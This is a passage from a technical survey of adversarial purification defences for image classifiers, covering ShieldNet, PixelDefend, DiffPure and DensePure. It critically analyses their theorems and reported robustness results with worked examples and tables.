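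The anti-adversary layer in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) is a defence that tries to compute something like $\beta_0$ directly. Before the classifier labels an image, the layer takes a few gradient steps on the image to lower the classifier's loss. The correct label is unknown, so the layer uses the label the classifier already predicts. If an attack has made the classifier label a frog as a truck, the layer changes the image to make the classifier more confident in that wrong label.

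An exact version of this layer would never change a label, so any added robustness must come from making the attacker's search harder. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested the layer with an attack that uses only the predicted labels. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 79.2% to 66.6%, the same as for the classifier without the layer.

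Theagarajan and Bhanu interpreted Theorem 2 as a limit "beyond which an image cannot be further purified" and looked for it experimentally. They ran attacked images through four purifiers, averaged the outputs and repeated the process six times. After three or four rounds, depending on the dataset, the images hardly changed further, and two measures of a separate network's uncertainty also levelled off. They concluded that the images had reached the lower bound.

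This doesn't follow, because a purifier that returns every input untouched also stops changing images in the first round, and its loss can be as high as the attacker likes. The uncertainty measures are better evidence, but neither uses the correct label, and a network can be confident and wrong. Testing the claim would require comparing the classifier's loss on the final images with its minimum over the ball.

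### Two points on a line

The gap between the bound and what a purifier can achieve shows up even with one-dimensional "images". Let class A consist of the single point 0 and class B of the single point 1, both equally common. The classifier is slightly flawed, with its boundary at 0.3 where 0.5 would be safer. It assigns class B the probability

$$P_\theta(B \mid t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(t-0.3)}}.$$

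First let $\varepsilon = 0.4$. Inputs from A lie between −0.4 and 0.4, and inputs from B between 0.6 and 1.4. Without a purifier, an attacker can move A to 0.35, which the classifier mislabels as B with a probability of 62%. A purifier can prevent all such errors because the two intervals do not overlap. The ideal map of Theorem 1 sends every input below 0.5 to 0 and every other input to 1, with an average loss of 0.025. The map of Theorem 2 sends the inputs to −0.4 and 1.4 instead, the points in each ball furthest from the wrong class, which lowers the loss to about 0.0005. It moves even clean inputs away from the data, to exaggerated versions of their class.

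Now let $\varepsilon = 0.6$. The intervals become −0.6 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 1.6, which overlap between 0.4 and 0.6. The input 0.5 may be A moved up by 0.5 or B moved down by 0.5. Let $r$ be the probability that the classifier outputs "A" after the purifier processes 0.5. The classifier is wrong with probability $1-r$ if the input came from A and $r$ if it came from B. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, whatever the purifier does. The table compares the two cases, with $p(\delta)$ uniform over the ball.

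| Quantity | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound in Theorem 2 | 0.0005 | 0.00006 |
| PAR loss that a purifier can reach | 0.0005 | no lower than 0.116 |
| Lowest possible error rate, random perturbations | 0% | 8.3% |
| Lowest possible error rate, attacker picks the perturbation | 0% | 50% |

The figure 0.116 is the conditional entropy. One input in six falls in the overlap, where both labels are equally likely, and $\tfrac{1}{6}\ln 2 \approx 0.116$. Even the best guess is wrong for half of these inputs, which gives the 8.3%.

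The bound from Theorem 2, in the first row, can only fall or stay the same as $\varepsilon$ grows, because a larger ball also contains points with lower loss. This is the wrong direction, since a larger ball gives the attacker more options. The bound assumes a defender who can use the whole ball and already knows the answer, so it is a poor guide to how well a purifier can resist a strong attack.

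The limit of 50% applies to every defence. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, showed that if the allowed perturbations can make two examples from different classes identical, any classifier gets at most one of them right. From this they derived a formula for the lowest achievable error in any two-class problem, which gives 0 and one half for the two cases here. A purifier followed by a classifier is itself a classifier, so the limit still applies when the defence is placed outside the original model.

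Random draws don't avoid it either, because changing $r$ moves errors from one class to the other and their average stays at one half. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that, with two classes, for any randomised classifier some deterministic one does at least as well against an attacker. Randomness may still increase the computation an attack needs.

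A purifier can also confuse two classes that a perfect map would keep apart. *NADD* (2026) gives an example for diffusion models, with data clustered around 1 and −1 on a line. The purifier first adds noise to mask the perturbation, and a sample that started near 1 can then end up in the cluster around −1. More noise removes more of the attack but makes this error more likely.

### Low loss and correct labels

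Even a purifier that reached the bound in Theorem 2 could leave the classifier with a wrong label. Suppose the ball around an image of a frog contains two candidate images. On the first, the classifier assigns 40% to frog, 30% to cat and 30% to truck, so it answers correctly, with a loss of 0.92. On the second, it assigns 45% to frog and 55% to cat, so it answers "cat", with a loss of 0.80. If these are the only candidates, the optimal map picks the second, misclassified image, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label and not on how the rest is divided among the other labels.

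The same pair would mislead an attacker who maximises the loss, since the correctly labelled image has the higher loss. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, found that replacing the classification error with a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy in adversarial training removes every guarantee on the robustness of the trained classifier.

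A classifier with a lower average loss can also make more errors. If a classifier assigns the correct label a probability of 99% on 99 images and 1% on the hundredth, its average loss is 0.056 and it makes one error. If it assigns the correct label 90% on all 100 images, it makes no errors, but its average loss is almost twice as high, at 0.105.

However, a low enough PAR loss does limit the error rate. When a classifier is wrong, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that input is at least $\ln 2$. The error rate is therefore at most $L_{\text{PAR}}/\ln 2$, and a loss of 0.05 means no more than about 7% errors. But this error rate is for perturbations drawn from $p(\delta)$, which is not how an attacker chooses them.

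In the example on the line, a purifier trained with perturbations of up to 0.4 can reach zero training error, while an attacker allowed 0.6 causes errors at least half the time. The PAR loss doesn't reflect these errors because $p$ gives no weight to the larger perturbations. The same problem arises inside the ball when a purifier is trained only on one-step gradient attacks. These change almost every input value by exactly $\varepsilon$ up or down, so they provide no information about perturbations between these extremes. A uniform $p$ covers the whole ball, but a low PAR loss then mainly shows that the purifier and classifier together withstand most random perturbations, which is closer to PR than to worst-case robustness.

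The obvious remedy is to put the attacker's maximisation back into the training loss. Lin and colleagues did this in AToP, whose objective is

$$L_{\text{gen}}(\omega) + \lambda \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x', y),$$

where $x'$ is the purified version of $x+\delta$ and $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the generative loss. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this fine-tuning raised one purifier's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.73% to 59.18%, without any change to the classifier. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the gain was under two points. The maximum in the formula is also only an approximation in practice, since Lin and colleagues made their training examples with a single gradient step.

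*AMRM-Pure* (2026) likewise attacks the purifier and classifier together, then trains the purifier to lower the classifier's loss on the attacked images. It generates these images before fine-tuning, so they target the original purifier, and the worst perturbations for the fine-tuned purifier may be different.

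## ShieldNet and its test results

The two theorems describe ideal purifiers but give no method for building one. Theagarajan and colleagues built ShieldNet as an approximation, using the generative model PixelCNN++ as the random transformation. PixelCNN++ is a refinement of the PixelCNN used in PixelDefend. It replaces the 256 separate probabilities for each number in an image with a few smooth, bell-shaped curves, and takes the probability of each value from the area under them. Neighbouring values such as 120 and 121 therefore tend to get similar probabilities.

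### One image through the shield

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a frog so that a ResNet labels it "truck". The PixelCNN++ draws ten transformed versions of the altered picture, which differ because each is a separate random draw. The ResNet scores all ten, and ShieldNet averages the scores and picks the label with the highest average. If the ResNet gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on seven versions and 0.1 on the other three, the average is 0.66, so ShieldNet labels the picture "frog" even though three of the versions still fooled the classifier.

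The PAR loss averages the losses of the separate draws, which in this example gives 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.76. The loss of the averaged prediction is lower, at −ln 0.66 = 0.42. The loss of a shield's averaged prediction is never higher than its PAR loss, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the probabilities, and also of the scores before the softmax.

Averaging doesn't help on every image, though. When the classifier is nearly certain about each version, averaging amounts to a majority vote. If each version independently has a 70% chance of being labeled "frog" correctly and is otherwise labeled "truck", more than half of the ten are right about 85% of the time. If the chance is 40%, this falls to 17%. Averaging ten versions is therefore more accurate than using one when the transformation usually works, but less accurate when it usually fails. An attacker who can push the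 chance of a correct label on each version well below one half will usually make the averaged prediction wrong.

### What training changes

ShieldNet's training adjusts only the PixelCNN++, using the fixed classifier's loss on the transformed images. PixelDefend does not use this loss, and it picks the most probable allowed value at each position, whereas ShieldNet samples a value randomly.

The difference affects how far an operator can reuse each defence. Song and colleagues placed the same PixelDefend in front of a ResNet and a VGG (an older classifier design with a plain stack of layers) and used it unmodified against every attack. A ShieldNet is fitted to one classifier and to the attacks in its training set, but it can learn which changes help that classifier, information that a model of image density doesn't contain.

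### The 2019 comparison

Theagarajan and colleagues tested ShieldNet on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ResNet and VGG classifiers and five attacks. In the main comparison, the shield faced the kind of attack it was fitted to. Theagarajan calls this "intra-attack" in the 2020 dissertation that includes the same work, *Increasing the Robustness of Deep Learning Models Using Generative Networks*.

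The table gives accuracies in percent for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual one. FGSM takes one gradient step and BIM takes several.

| Defence | FGSM | BIM | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0 | Song and colleagues |
| FGSM adversarial training | 91 | 0 | Song and colleagues |
| FGSM adversarial training | 79.13 | 6.73 | Theagarajan and colleagues |
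| PixelDefend | 24 | 25 | Song and colleagues |
| PixelDefend and FGSM adversarial training | 67 | 56 | Song and colleagues |
| ShieldNet | 70.52 | 68.86 | Theagarajan and colleagues |

ShieldNet does about equally well under FGSM and BIM. Adversarial training with FGSM beats it under FGSM but fails almost completely under BIM. Song and colleagues' version of the FGSM-trained network scored 88% under FGSM at 2/255 and 91% at both 8/255 and 16/255. Its accuracy didn't fall as the attack got stronger, which suggests that the network had learned to recognise this type of perturbation without becoming robust in general.

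Theagarajan and colleagues used the PixelDefend accuracies that Song and colleagues had published, so the comparison combines tests from two laboratories. Both groups also tested FGSM adversarial training, and their results differ by 12 points under FGSM and 7 under BIM, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary between the laboratories. ShieldNet's 44-point lead over PixelDefend under BIM is much larger, but some of it comes from the choice of setting.

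PixelDefend may change each pixel value by up to 16/255, so it has no margin against an attack of the same size. At 8/255, its accuracy was 46%. It also does worse with a ResNet than with a VGG, where its accuracy was 48% under BIM at 16/255, and it was not fitted to any attack. Under DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, PixelDefend's accuracy with the ResNet was already 80% and 78%, so a better purifier could add little.

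Theagarajan and colleagues' table also omits the stronger published competitor, PixelDefend combined with an FGSM-trained classifier. ShieldNet's lead under BIM falls to 13 points against that combination. The omission is defensible if the operator cannot retrain the classifier, since ShieldNet achieved its result without retraining.

### Unseen attacks, transfer and p-values

A shield trained against one attack might fail against others. Theagarajan and colleagues tested shields on attacks absent from their training, using a ResNet on both datasets, and concluded that the defence generalises. The test addresses the simplest kind of overfitting, in which a shield learns to undo one attack's pattern. However, FGSM and BIM both follow the gradient of the same classifier's loss, so a new attack of this kind differs less from the training attacks than one that targets the shield would.

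Another test used transfer attacks, in which the adversarial examples are computed on a different network. FGSM examples reduced an unprotected VGG's accuracy to 20.77%, and ShieldNet raised it to 72.60%. This is an easier test than a direct attack because the attacker never uses the gradient of the network under attack.

To compare densities, Theagarajan and colleagues plotted the PixelCNN p-values of clean CIFAR-10 test images, images attacked at 8/255, and the attacked images after the transformation, as Song and colleagues had done for PixelDefend. The transformation brought the p-values closer to an even spread and made DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images barely distinguishable from clean ones.

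P-values are only a secondary check on ShieldNet. Uesato and colleagues found images that were probable but still mislabelled, so a high p-value after the transformation does not guarantee a correct label.

### What the main tables leave out

In the main tables, the attacker knows every weight of the classifier but ignores the shield. The attack computes a perturbation that fools the bare ResNet, and the PixelCNN++ then transforms the perturbed image. The accuracies therefore measure how well ShieldNet handles perturbations that were not designed to defeat it. Only the paper's supplement describes an attack on the two models together.

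Theagarajan calls ShieldNet a "white box defense", but a year later Theagarajan and Bhanu list it among defences against black-box attacks.

The attacks are also short. Song and colleagues ran BIM for 10 rounds at 8/255 and 20 rounds at 16/255, changing each pixel value by 1/255 per round. At 16/255, a value needs 16 of the 20 rounds to reach the edge of the ball, which leaves few rounds for the attack to change direction. Longer runs with several random starting points might find more damaging perturbations, even against the bare classifier.

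ShieldNet's 68.86% accuracy at 16/255 is probably too high to be its worst-case robustness. In 2026, the best adversarially trained classifier on RobustBench keeps 75.28% at 8/255, after years of work on training methods. An ordinary ResNet behind a 2019 purifier is unlikely to come that close at twice the radius, so the attacks on ShieldNet were probably much weaker than RobustBench's.

Theagarajan and colleagues report the bare classifiers' accuracy on clean images, but their main tables omit the accuracy on clean images that pass through the shield. An operator needs both numbers to tell whether the shield lowers clean accuracy, as PixelDefend did by 7 points for both the ResNet and the VGG on CIFAR-10.

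If attackers alter one image in a hundred, a 7-point drop in accuracy on the other 99 adds about seven errors, while perfectly protecting the altered image prevents at most one. The defense can still be worthwhile when the attacked image is the one that matters, as with a forged face at a security gate. Readers need the accuracy on unaltered images to work out how many errors the defense adds.

### The 2021 follow-up

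Another drawback of accuracy is that no one knows the correct labels once the system is in use. Theagarajan wrote in a dissertation that accuracy is therefore an unreliable sign that an image is "adversarial-free". To address this, Theagarajan and Bhanu added a detector to the purifiers. It is a Bayesian neural network, which has a distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The detector samples the weights several times, makes a prediction for the image with each sample, and computes two measures of uncertainty from the predictions. If either measure exceeds its threshold, the image goes to the purifiers and then back to the detector. The system rejects an image that the detector still flags after three or four rounds.

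Theagarajan and Bhanu set the thresholds by attacking images with the smallest possible perturbation, 1/255, and taking the mean uncertainty minus three standard deviations. This makes the detector lean towards flagging images as attacked. In a CIFAR-10 test at 13/255 with a mix of attacked and unattacked images, it classified 79.34% correctly as one or the other. False alarms made up 15.26% of all the images, and missed attacks 5.40%.

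The new setting also hides the classifier from the defender, who sees only the label it gives to each image and has to train ShieldNet on a substitute. For CIFAR-10, Theagarajan and Bhanu trained an image generator on a quarter of the original training images and had the hidden classifier label the generated images. A substitute trained on both sets of images reached 85.79% accuracy, compared with 58.16% without the generated images and 95.31% for the hidden classifier.

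The substitute for a hidden classifier of 100 celebrities' faces was trained on photographs of other celebrities. The hidden classifier labeled each photograph with one of its 100 names. Although these labels were all wrong, the substitute trained on them reached 74.58% accuracy, compared with 90.32% for the hidden classifier.

The next table lists accuracies in percent under PGD for the versions with the least access to the original training data. MagNet is a purifier built on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Each purifier runs inside the new framework, so it can process an image more than once. For Tiny ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the classifier's top five.

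| Dataset | Limit | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | MagNet | PixelDefend | ShieldNet | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 26/255 | 96.45 | 24.51 | 82.83 | 80.43 | 86.42 | 88.41 |
| Vehicles | 13/255 | 94.68 | 15.89 | 80.55 | 73.39 | 81.25 | 82.48 |
| Celebrity faces | 13/255 | 90.32 | 22.03 | 61.93 | 59.10 | 64.05 | 65.78 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 26/255 | 72.30 | 8.24 | 40.17 | 35.16 | 41.28 | 42.86 |

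ShieldNet is the best single purifier on all four datasets, but its lead over PixelDefend is now 5 to 8 points, down from 44 in the 2019 comparison. Its lead over MagNet is less than 4 points, and MagNet does slightly better on the vehicle images under BIM (82.79% against 81.08%). On the traffic signs and faces, results varied by about 3 points between repetitions. The evidence that PAR's objective improves on simpler purifiers is therefore modest, even when one laboratory runs all of them.

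The attacks are again indirect. Theagarajan and Bhanu computed the perturbations on the attacker's own VGG and transferred them to a hidden ResNet. This explains why the undefended classifier keeps 24.51% accuracy on traffic signs at 26/255, while a direct BIM attack at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of Song and colleagues' ResNet to zero on CIFAR-10.

Six further attacks work by querying a classifier up to 1,000 times per image. On CIFAR-10, the combined defence raised accuracy under these attacks from 15.57–24.58% to 56.73–66.19%. But the attackers queried the undefended classifier and passed only the finished images to the defence. A real attacker would query the deployed system, with its purifiers on.

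Theagarajan and Bhanu also tested whether purification harms images that don't need it. They used attacked images that had failed to fool the classifier, and on CIFAR-10, 98.9% of these kept their label after one round. This only partly fills the gap left by the 2019 tables, because the images were probably easier than average and a label counted as correct if it matched the classifier's earlier answer, even when that answer was wrong.

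Finally, they measured how long an attacker with two graphics cards needs to make 50 successful PGD images for CIFAR-10 at 26/255.

| What the attacker knows | Time for 50 successful images |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the defence | 34 hours |
| PixelDefend only | 25 hours |
| MagNet only | 17 hours |
| ShieldNet only | 14 hours |
| MagNet and ShieldNet | 5.4 hours |
| Detector only | 10 minutes |
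| Detector only, every image purified at least once | 31 hours |
| Detector and all three purifiers | 6 minutes |

An attacker gains more from knowing the details of ShieldNet than those of the other two purifiers. Theagarajan and Bhanu attribute the long attack times partly to the randomness of ShieldNet and PixelDefend. But PixelDefend as published is deterministic, and it still took longer to break than ShieldNet.

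The shortest attack times involve the detector. An attacker who knows it can bypass the purifiers by finding an image that fools the classifier while keeping both uncertainties below their thresholds. Requiring one round of purification raises the attack time from 10 minutes to 31 hours. The test with full knowledge apparently had no such requirement, so the attack may have succeeded in six minutes by bypassing the purifiers rather than defeating them. Theagarajan and Bhanu respond that full knowledge violates their assumptions, and describe the protection as "security through obscurity".

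## Purifying with diffusion models, and which inputs come back correctly

Since 2022, most new purifiers have used diffusion models instead of PixelCNN, which PixelDefend and ShieldNet used. Diffusion models generate better images than PixelCNN, and they work by adding and removing random noise. A purifier built from one is therefore a random transformation of the kind PAR describes, but it doesn't have to be trained on the classifier's loss. The mathematics of diffusion models is also simple enough to work out which inputs a purifier returns with the right label, a question the PAR theorems leave open.

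### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model has a forward process that gradually turns an image $x$ into noise and a reverse process that turns noise into an image. Time $t$ runs from 0 (the image) to 1 (almost pure noise). At time $t$ the noisy image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\; \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to nearly 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ gives the original image plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t = \sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$, so $\sigma_t$ measures the noise relative to the picture.

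To train the model, a programmer adds a random amount of noise to clean images and has a network predict that noise. The prediction also gives the score, $\nabla \log p_t(x_t)$, which is the direction in which the probability of the noisy image rises fastest. The reverse process takes many small steps. Each step moves the image slightly in that direction, which removes some noise, and then adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The process produces a new picture if it starts from pure noise, but if it starts from a photograph with moderate noise, the result usually resembles that photograph.

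### DiffPure and its two theorems

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built a purifier called DiffPure from an existing diffusion model. DiffPure runs the forward process on the attacked image up to a chosen time $t^*$, runs the reverse process back to 0, and gives the result to the classifier. On CIFAR-10 they mostly used $t^* = 0.1$, which takes 100 reverse steps. With the usual noise schedule, the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$ is then about 43 on the 0–255 pixel scale, about five times the standard attack limit of 8. The diffusion model is trained without the classifier or any attack, so the same DiffPure can work with different classifiers.

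One of their two theorems concerns the forward process. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noise up to time $t$, and $q_t$ the same for attacked images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. Nie and colleagues showed that

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, g(t)^2 \int p_t(x)\, \big\|\nabla \log p_t(x) - \nabla \log q_t(x)\big\|_2^2 \, dx \;\le\; 0,$$

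where $g(t)$ sets how fast the forward process adds noise. The right-hand side is minus an average squared difference between the two scores, so the divergence falls for as long as the distributions differ.

This convergence theorem doesn't establish how close the distributions are at $t^*$. Suppose an attack moves every number in a photograph by 8 steps. The perturbation has an ℓ2 length of $8\sqrt{3072} \approx 443$ steps, while the noise at $t^* = 0.1$ has a standard deviation of 43 steps in any direction. The noisy versions of the two images are therefore centred about ten standard deviations apart, and an observer who knew the perturbation could tell them apart almost without error. Getting them within one standard deviation would take a $t^*$ of about 0.5, where the noise swamps the picture. Over a whole dataset, each image has its own perturbation, which makes the two distributions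 harder to separate, but the theorem still doesn't guarantee that the difference is negligible. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *ADBM* that DiffPure relies on the noised distributions being close, although they often differ noticeably.

*NADD* also points out that the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that the purified image belongs to the original class. At $t = 1$ the clean and attacked distributions coincide because both are noise, so the reverse process can produce an image of any class.

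Their other theorem limits the damage. Suppose that the length of the learned score never exceeds $C_s/2$. Then with probability at least $1-q$, the purified image $\hat{x}$ satisfies

$$\|\hat{x} - x\|_2 \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 + \sigma_{t^*} C_q + \gamma\, C_s,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\gamma = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln \alpha_{t^*}$, and $C_q = \sqrt{2d + 4\sqrt{d \ln(1/q)} + 4\ln(1/q)}$ for images with $d$ numbers. Both $\sigma_{t^*}$ and $\gamma$ grow with $t^*$, so more noise allows the purified image to end up further from the clean one.

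This distance bound is very loose. With pixel values between 0 and 1, two CIFAR-10 images can be at most about 55 apart, and the bound's middle term alone is almost 14 at $t^* = 0.1$ and 95% probability. The proof adds the length of the denoising correction to the length of the noise, as though the correction cancelled none of the noise. The bound is also lowest at $t^* = 0$, where it equals the size of the attack, so it can't show that purification brings an image closer to the original.

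Together the theorems explain why DiffPure uses an intermediate noise level. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much removes the features that make a frog recognizable. Neither theorem gives the best level, so Nie and colleagues searched for it experimentally. Accuracy on clean images fell steadily as $t^*$ grew, from 91.0% at 0.075 to 89.0% at 0.1. Accuracy under attack rose at first and then fell, with the best $t^*$ between 0.075 and 0.15 depending on the type of attack. For photographs of faces attacked at 16/255, they used $t^*$ values of 0.4 and 0.5.

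When Li and colleagues used a stronger attack, they found that adding more noise increased robustness but lowered clean accuracy across the noise levels they tried. No single noise level is therefore best, and an operator has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness.

The upper limit may be abrupt. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) studied what happens when a diffusion model adds noise to images and removes it again. It found that the class of the image changed suddenly around the middle of the process, while some lower-level features of the original survived. A purified image can therefore keep the colours and textures of the input but belong to a different class.

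### Purified images are further from the clean ones

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked images farther from the clean originals. Nie and colleagues had described the reverse process as recovering the clean image, and their example pictures look that way. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, attacked images were on average 1.08 from the clean originals in ℓ2 distance, and purified images were 3.64 away. A measure of visual similarity also fell, from 0.965 to 0.796. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, with several attacks and samplers, and with random perturbations.

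The useful question is therefore which inputs come back as *some* image with the right label.

### The density of purified images

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, answered this for an ideal diffusion model whose score is exact. They leave out the noise-adding step, multiply the attacked image $x_a$ by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, and start the reverse process there. The process then treats $x_a$ as a photograph that already contains noise of size $\sigma$ (short for $\sigma_t$), and it draws from the photographs that could lie behind it. By Bayes' rule, the density of the purified image is

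$$P(\hat{x} = x \mid x_a) \;\propto\; p(x)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - x_a\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The factor $p(x)$ is larger for images that are common in the data, and the exponential is larger for images close to the input. A larger $\sigma$ weakens the penalty on distance and so gives more weight to $p(x)$.

For their analysis, Xiao and colleagues assume that the purifier returns the image with the highest density under this formula. Let $x_0$ be an image that the classifier labels correctly, and let $x'$ be a rival image with a different label. The purifier prefers $x_0$ to $x'$ if

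$$p(x_0)\, e^{-\|x_0 - x_a\|^2/2\sigma^2} \;>\; p(x')\, e^{-\|x' - x_a\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Taking logarithms turns this into

$$\ln\frac{p(x_0)}{p(x')} \;>\; \frac{\|x_0 - x_a\|^2 - \|x' - x_a\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Writing $x' - x_a$ as $(x' - x_0) - (x_a - x_0)$ and expanding the square cancels the term $\|x_a - x_0\|^2$, which leaves

$$(x_a - x_0)^\top (x' - x_0) \;<\; \sigma^2 \ln\frac{p(x_0)}{p(x')} + \frac{\|x' - x_0\|^2}{2}.$$

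The input $x_a$ appears only to the first power, so the condition describes a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. Dividing by the distance $D = \|x' - x_0\|$ gives a more readable version. The attacker may move the input from $x_0$ towards the rival by any amount less than

$$\frac{D}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{D}\ln\frac{p(x_0)}{p(x')}.$$

If the two images have equal density, the boundary lies halfway between them. If $x_0$ has the higher density, the boundary moves towards the rival, and the shift grows with $\sigma^2$.

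The purifier can't return a wrong image if the input satisfies this condition for every rival. These inputs form an intersection of half-spaces, which is a convex set around $x_0$. If an attacked frog photograph instead lands in the convex set around a different frog photograph, the purifier returns that other photograph and the classifier still labels it "frog". The set of inputs that come back with the right label is therefore the union of the convex sets around all images with that label.

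This is an explicit adversary-free region, which the PAR theorems don't provide. The union can have an awkward shape, and finding the largest ball around $x_0$ that fits inside it is typically NP-hard. Finding the largest such ball inside one convex set is tractable, but the resulting radius, though safe, may be much too small.

### Two images, one three times as dense

Suppose the data consist of two "images" on a line, A at 0 and B at 1, and A is three times as common as B. The distance $D$ is 1, so the purifier returns A for every input below

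$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \sigma^2 \ln 3.$$

At $\sigma = 0.5$ the boundary is $0.5 + 0.25 \times 1.099 \approx 0.77$. At $\sigma = 1$ it is about 1.60, which is beyond B, so the purifier turns an unattacked B into A.

The table also gives the share of random draws that return A. The odds of A against B at input $z$ are $3\exp\big((1-2z)/2\sigma^2\big)$ to 1.

| Input | Densest, σ = 0.5 | Draws giving A, σ = 0.5 | Densest, σ = 1 | Draws giving A, σ = 1 |
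|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (A itself) | A | 96% | A | 83% |
| 0.5 | A | 75% | A | 75% |
| 0.8 | B | 47% | A | 69% |
| 1 (B itself) | B | 29% | A | 65% |

At $\sigma = 0.5$, an attacker must move A by 0.77 to change its label, but B by only 0.23. These margins add up to 1, the distance between the images, and more noise only shifts margin from the rarer image to the more common one. In this example, the smallest noise would give the best worst-case protection because the purifier would return the nearest data point.

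Real purifiers need noise because a model of photographs gives some density to nearly every image, including the attacked one. With $\sigma$ close to zero, the exponential factor would penalise any change so heavily that the purifier would return its input unchanged. Noise lets the density move the image away from the input, but as the example shows, it also makes the purifier return some images incorrectly, starting with unusual ones.

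### The densest image, a single draw or a vote

DiffPure makes one random draw instead of computing the densest image. At an input of 0.5, the draw gives A 75% of the time and B 25%, while the densest-image rule always gives A. Single draws at $\sigma = 0.5$ would also mislabel 29% of clean B inputs, all of which the rule labels correctly.

DiffPure makes the draws even less reliable because it adds random noise to the input before running the reverse process. The share of draws that return a clean A correctly falls from 96% to about 88%, and the share for a clean B falls from 71% to about 63%.

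The practical version of DensePure runs the reverse process 40 times with different random seeds, classifies each result and returns the most common label. At an input of 0.5, this vote returns A more than 99.9% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy for a clean B at $\sigma = 1$, where a single draw returns B 35% of the time but a vote of 40 almost never does.

With only two images, the vote and the densest-image rule agree, apart from random variation in the draws. They can disagree when one class has more images than the other. Suppose an input is equally far from one truck photograph with probability 0.4 and two frog photographs with probability 0.3 each. The densest image is the truck, but 60% of draws are frogs, so a vote over enough draws returns "frog". Such a vote picks the label with the highest total probability, which is the best possible guess if the input is a photograph with Gaussian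 noise of size $\sigma$ and the classifier is right on clean images. An attacker's perturbation is not Gaussian noise, so the vote is not guaranteed to be optimal against attacks.

A diffusion model can also denoise an image in one large step, which gives the average of the candidate images without a random draw. In the two-image example at input 0.5, that average is 0.25, which is neither A nor B. Using more steps gives sharper images but makes the result random. Xiao and colleagues found that more steps improved their results with a vote but worsened them without one. They suspect that single draws then landed more often on an image with the wrong label.

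### Where the description may fail

The region in DensePure's theorem consists of inputs whose purified version the classifier gives the same label as $x_0$. If the classifier labels a dense image of a truck as a frog, the region around that image counts as part of the frog region. The theorem's region is therefore free of adversarial examples only if the classifier correctly labels the dense images the purifier returns. Uesato and colleagues' attack on PixelCNN showed that dense but mislabelled images exist.

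Suppose the rival differs from the clean image by 8 steps in every number, and $\sigma$ is 43 steps as in DiffPure. By the half-space condition, the purifier will turn even the unattacked image into the rival once $\ln\big(p(x')/p(x_0)\big)$ exceeds $D^2/2\sigma^2 \approx 52$. That is an advantage of only about 0.024 bits for each of the image's 3,072 numbers. Ordinary attacks made images less probable by roughly 1.5 bits per number under PixelCNN. If diffusion models assign similar densities, the densest-image rule would easily undo ordinary attacks but would also easily fail against an attack that raises the density.

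Taken literally, the rule might also return the blurry or cartoon-like pictures that Karczewski and colleagues found at high densities, because at these dimensions removing texture could raise the density enough to outweigh a large distance. Random draws avoid this problem because they give typical images. The rule simplifies the proof, and nobody would want to deploy it exactly.

The remaining assumption is that the score is exact. Xiao and colleagues also give a theorem that the KL divergence between the ideal purifier's distribution and the learned one equals a form of the model's training loss. If so, a well-trained model would have nearly the ideal regions. But the purifier starts from one particular input, and the proof replaces the score's average error over paths from that input with its average error over all noisy images, which is what the training loss measures. The two averages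 can differ. A small training loss shows that the purifier is close to ideal for typical noisy photographs, but an attacker can look for an input where the score is poor.

This is a particular worry in the version without added noise, because the model is told that an attacked image is much noisier than it is. A CIFAR-10 photograph with noise of 43 steps lies about 2,400 steps from the original in ℓ2 distance, while an attacked one lies at most 443 away. In training, the model almost never received such a clean input labelled as that noisy. DiffPure avoids the mismatch by adding the noise, as does DensePure, which Xiao and colleagues use to obtain certificates.

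### Compression and randomness

DensePure's formula also helps explain a result from Yuezhang and Wei, who purified many slightly different versions of an image to separate the effect of the input from that of the purifier's random draws. The random draws caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as the differences between inputs did. The outputs from a single clean image spread over a radius of 3.28.

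When the random draws were fixed, the purifier instead shrank a cloud of inputs from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. Fixing the draws makes the purifier a deterministic function, which moves the whole neighbourhood to a new location as it compresses it. If the classifier is correct around that location, the attacker has only about a quarter of the original radius to work within.

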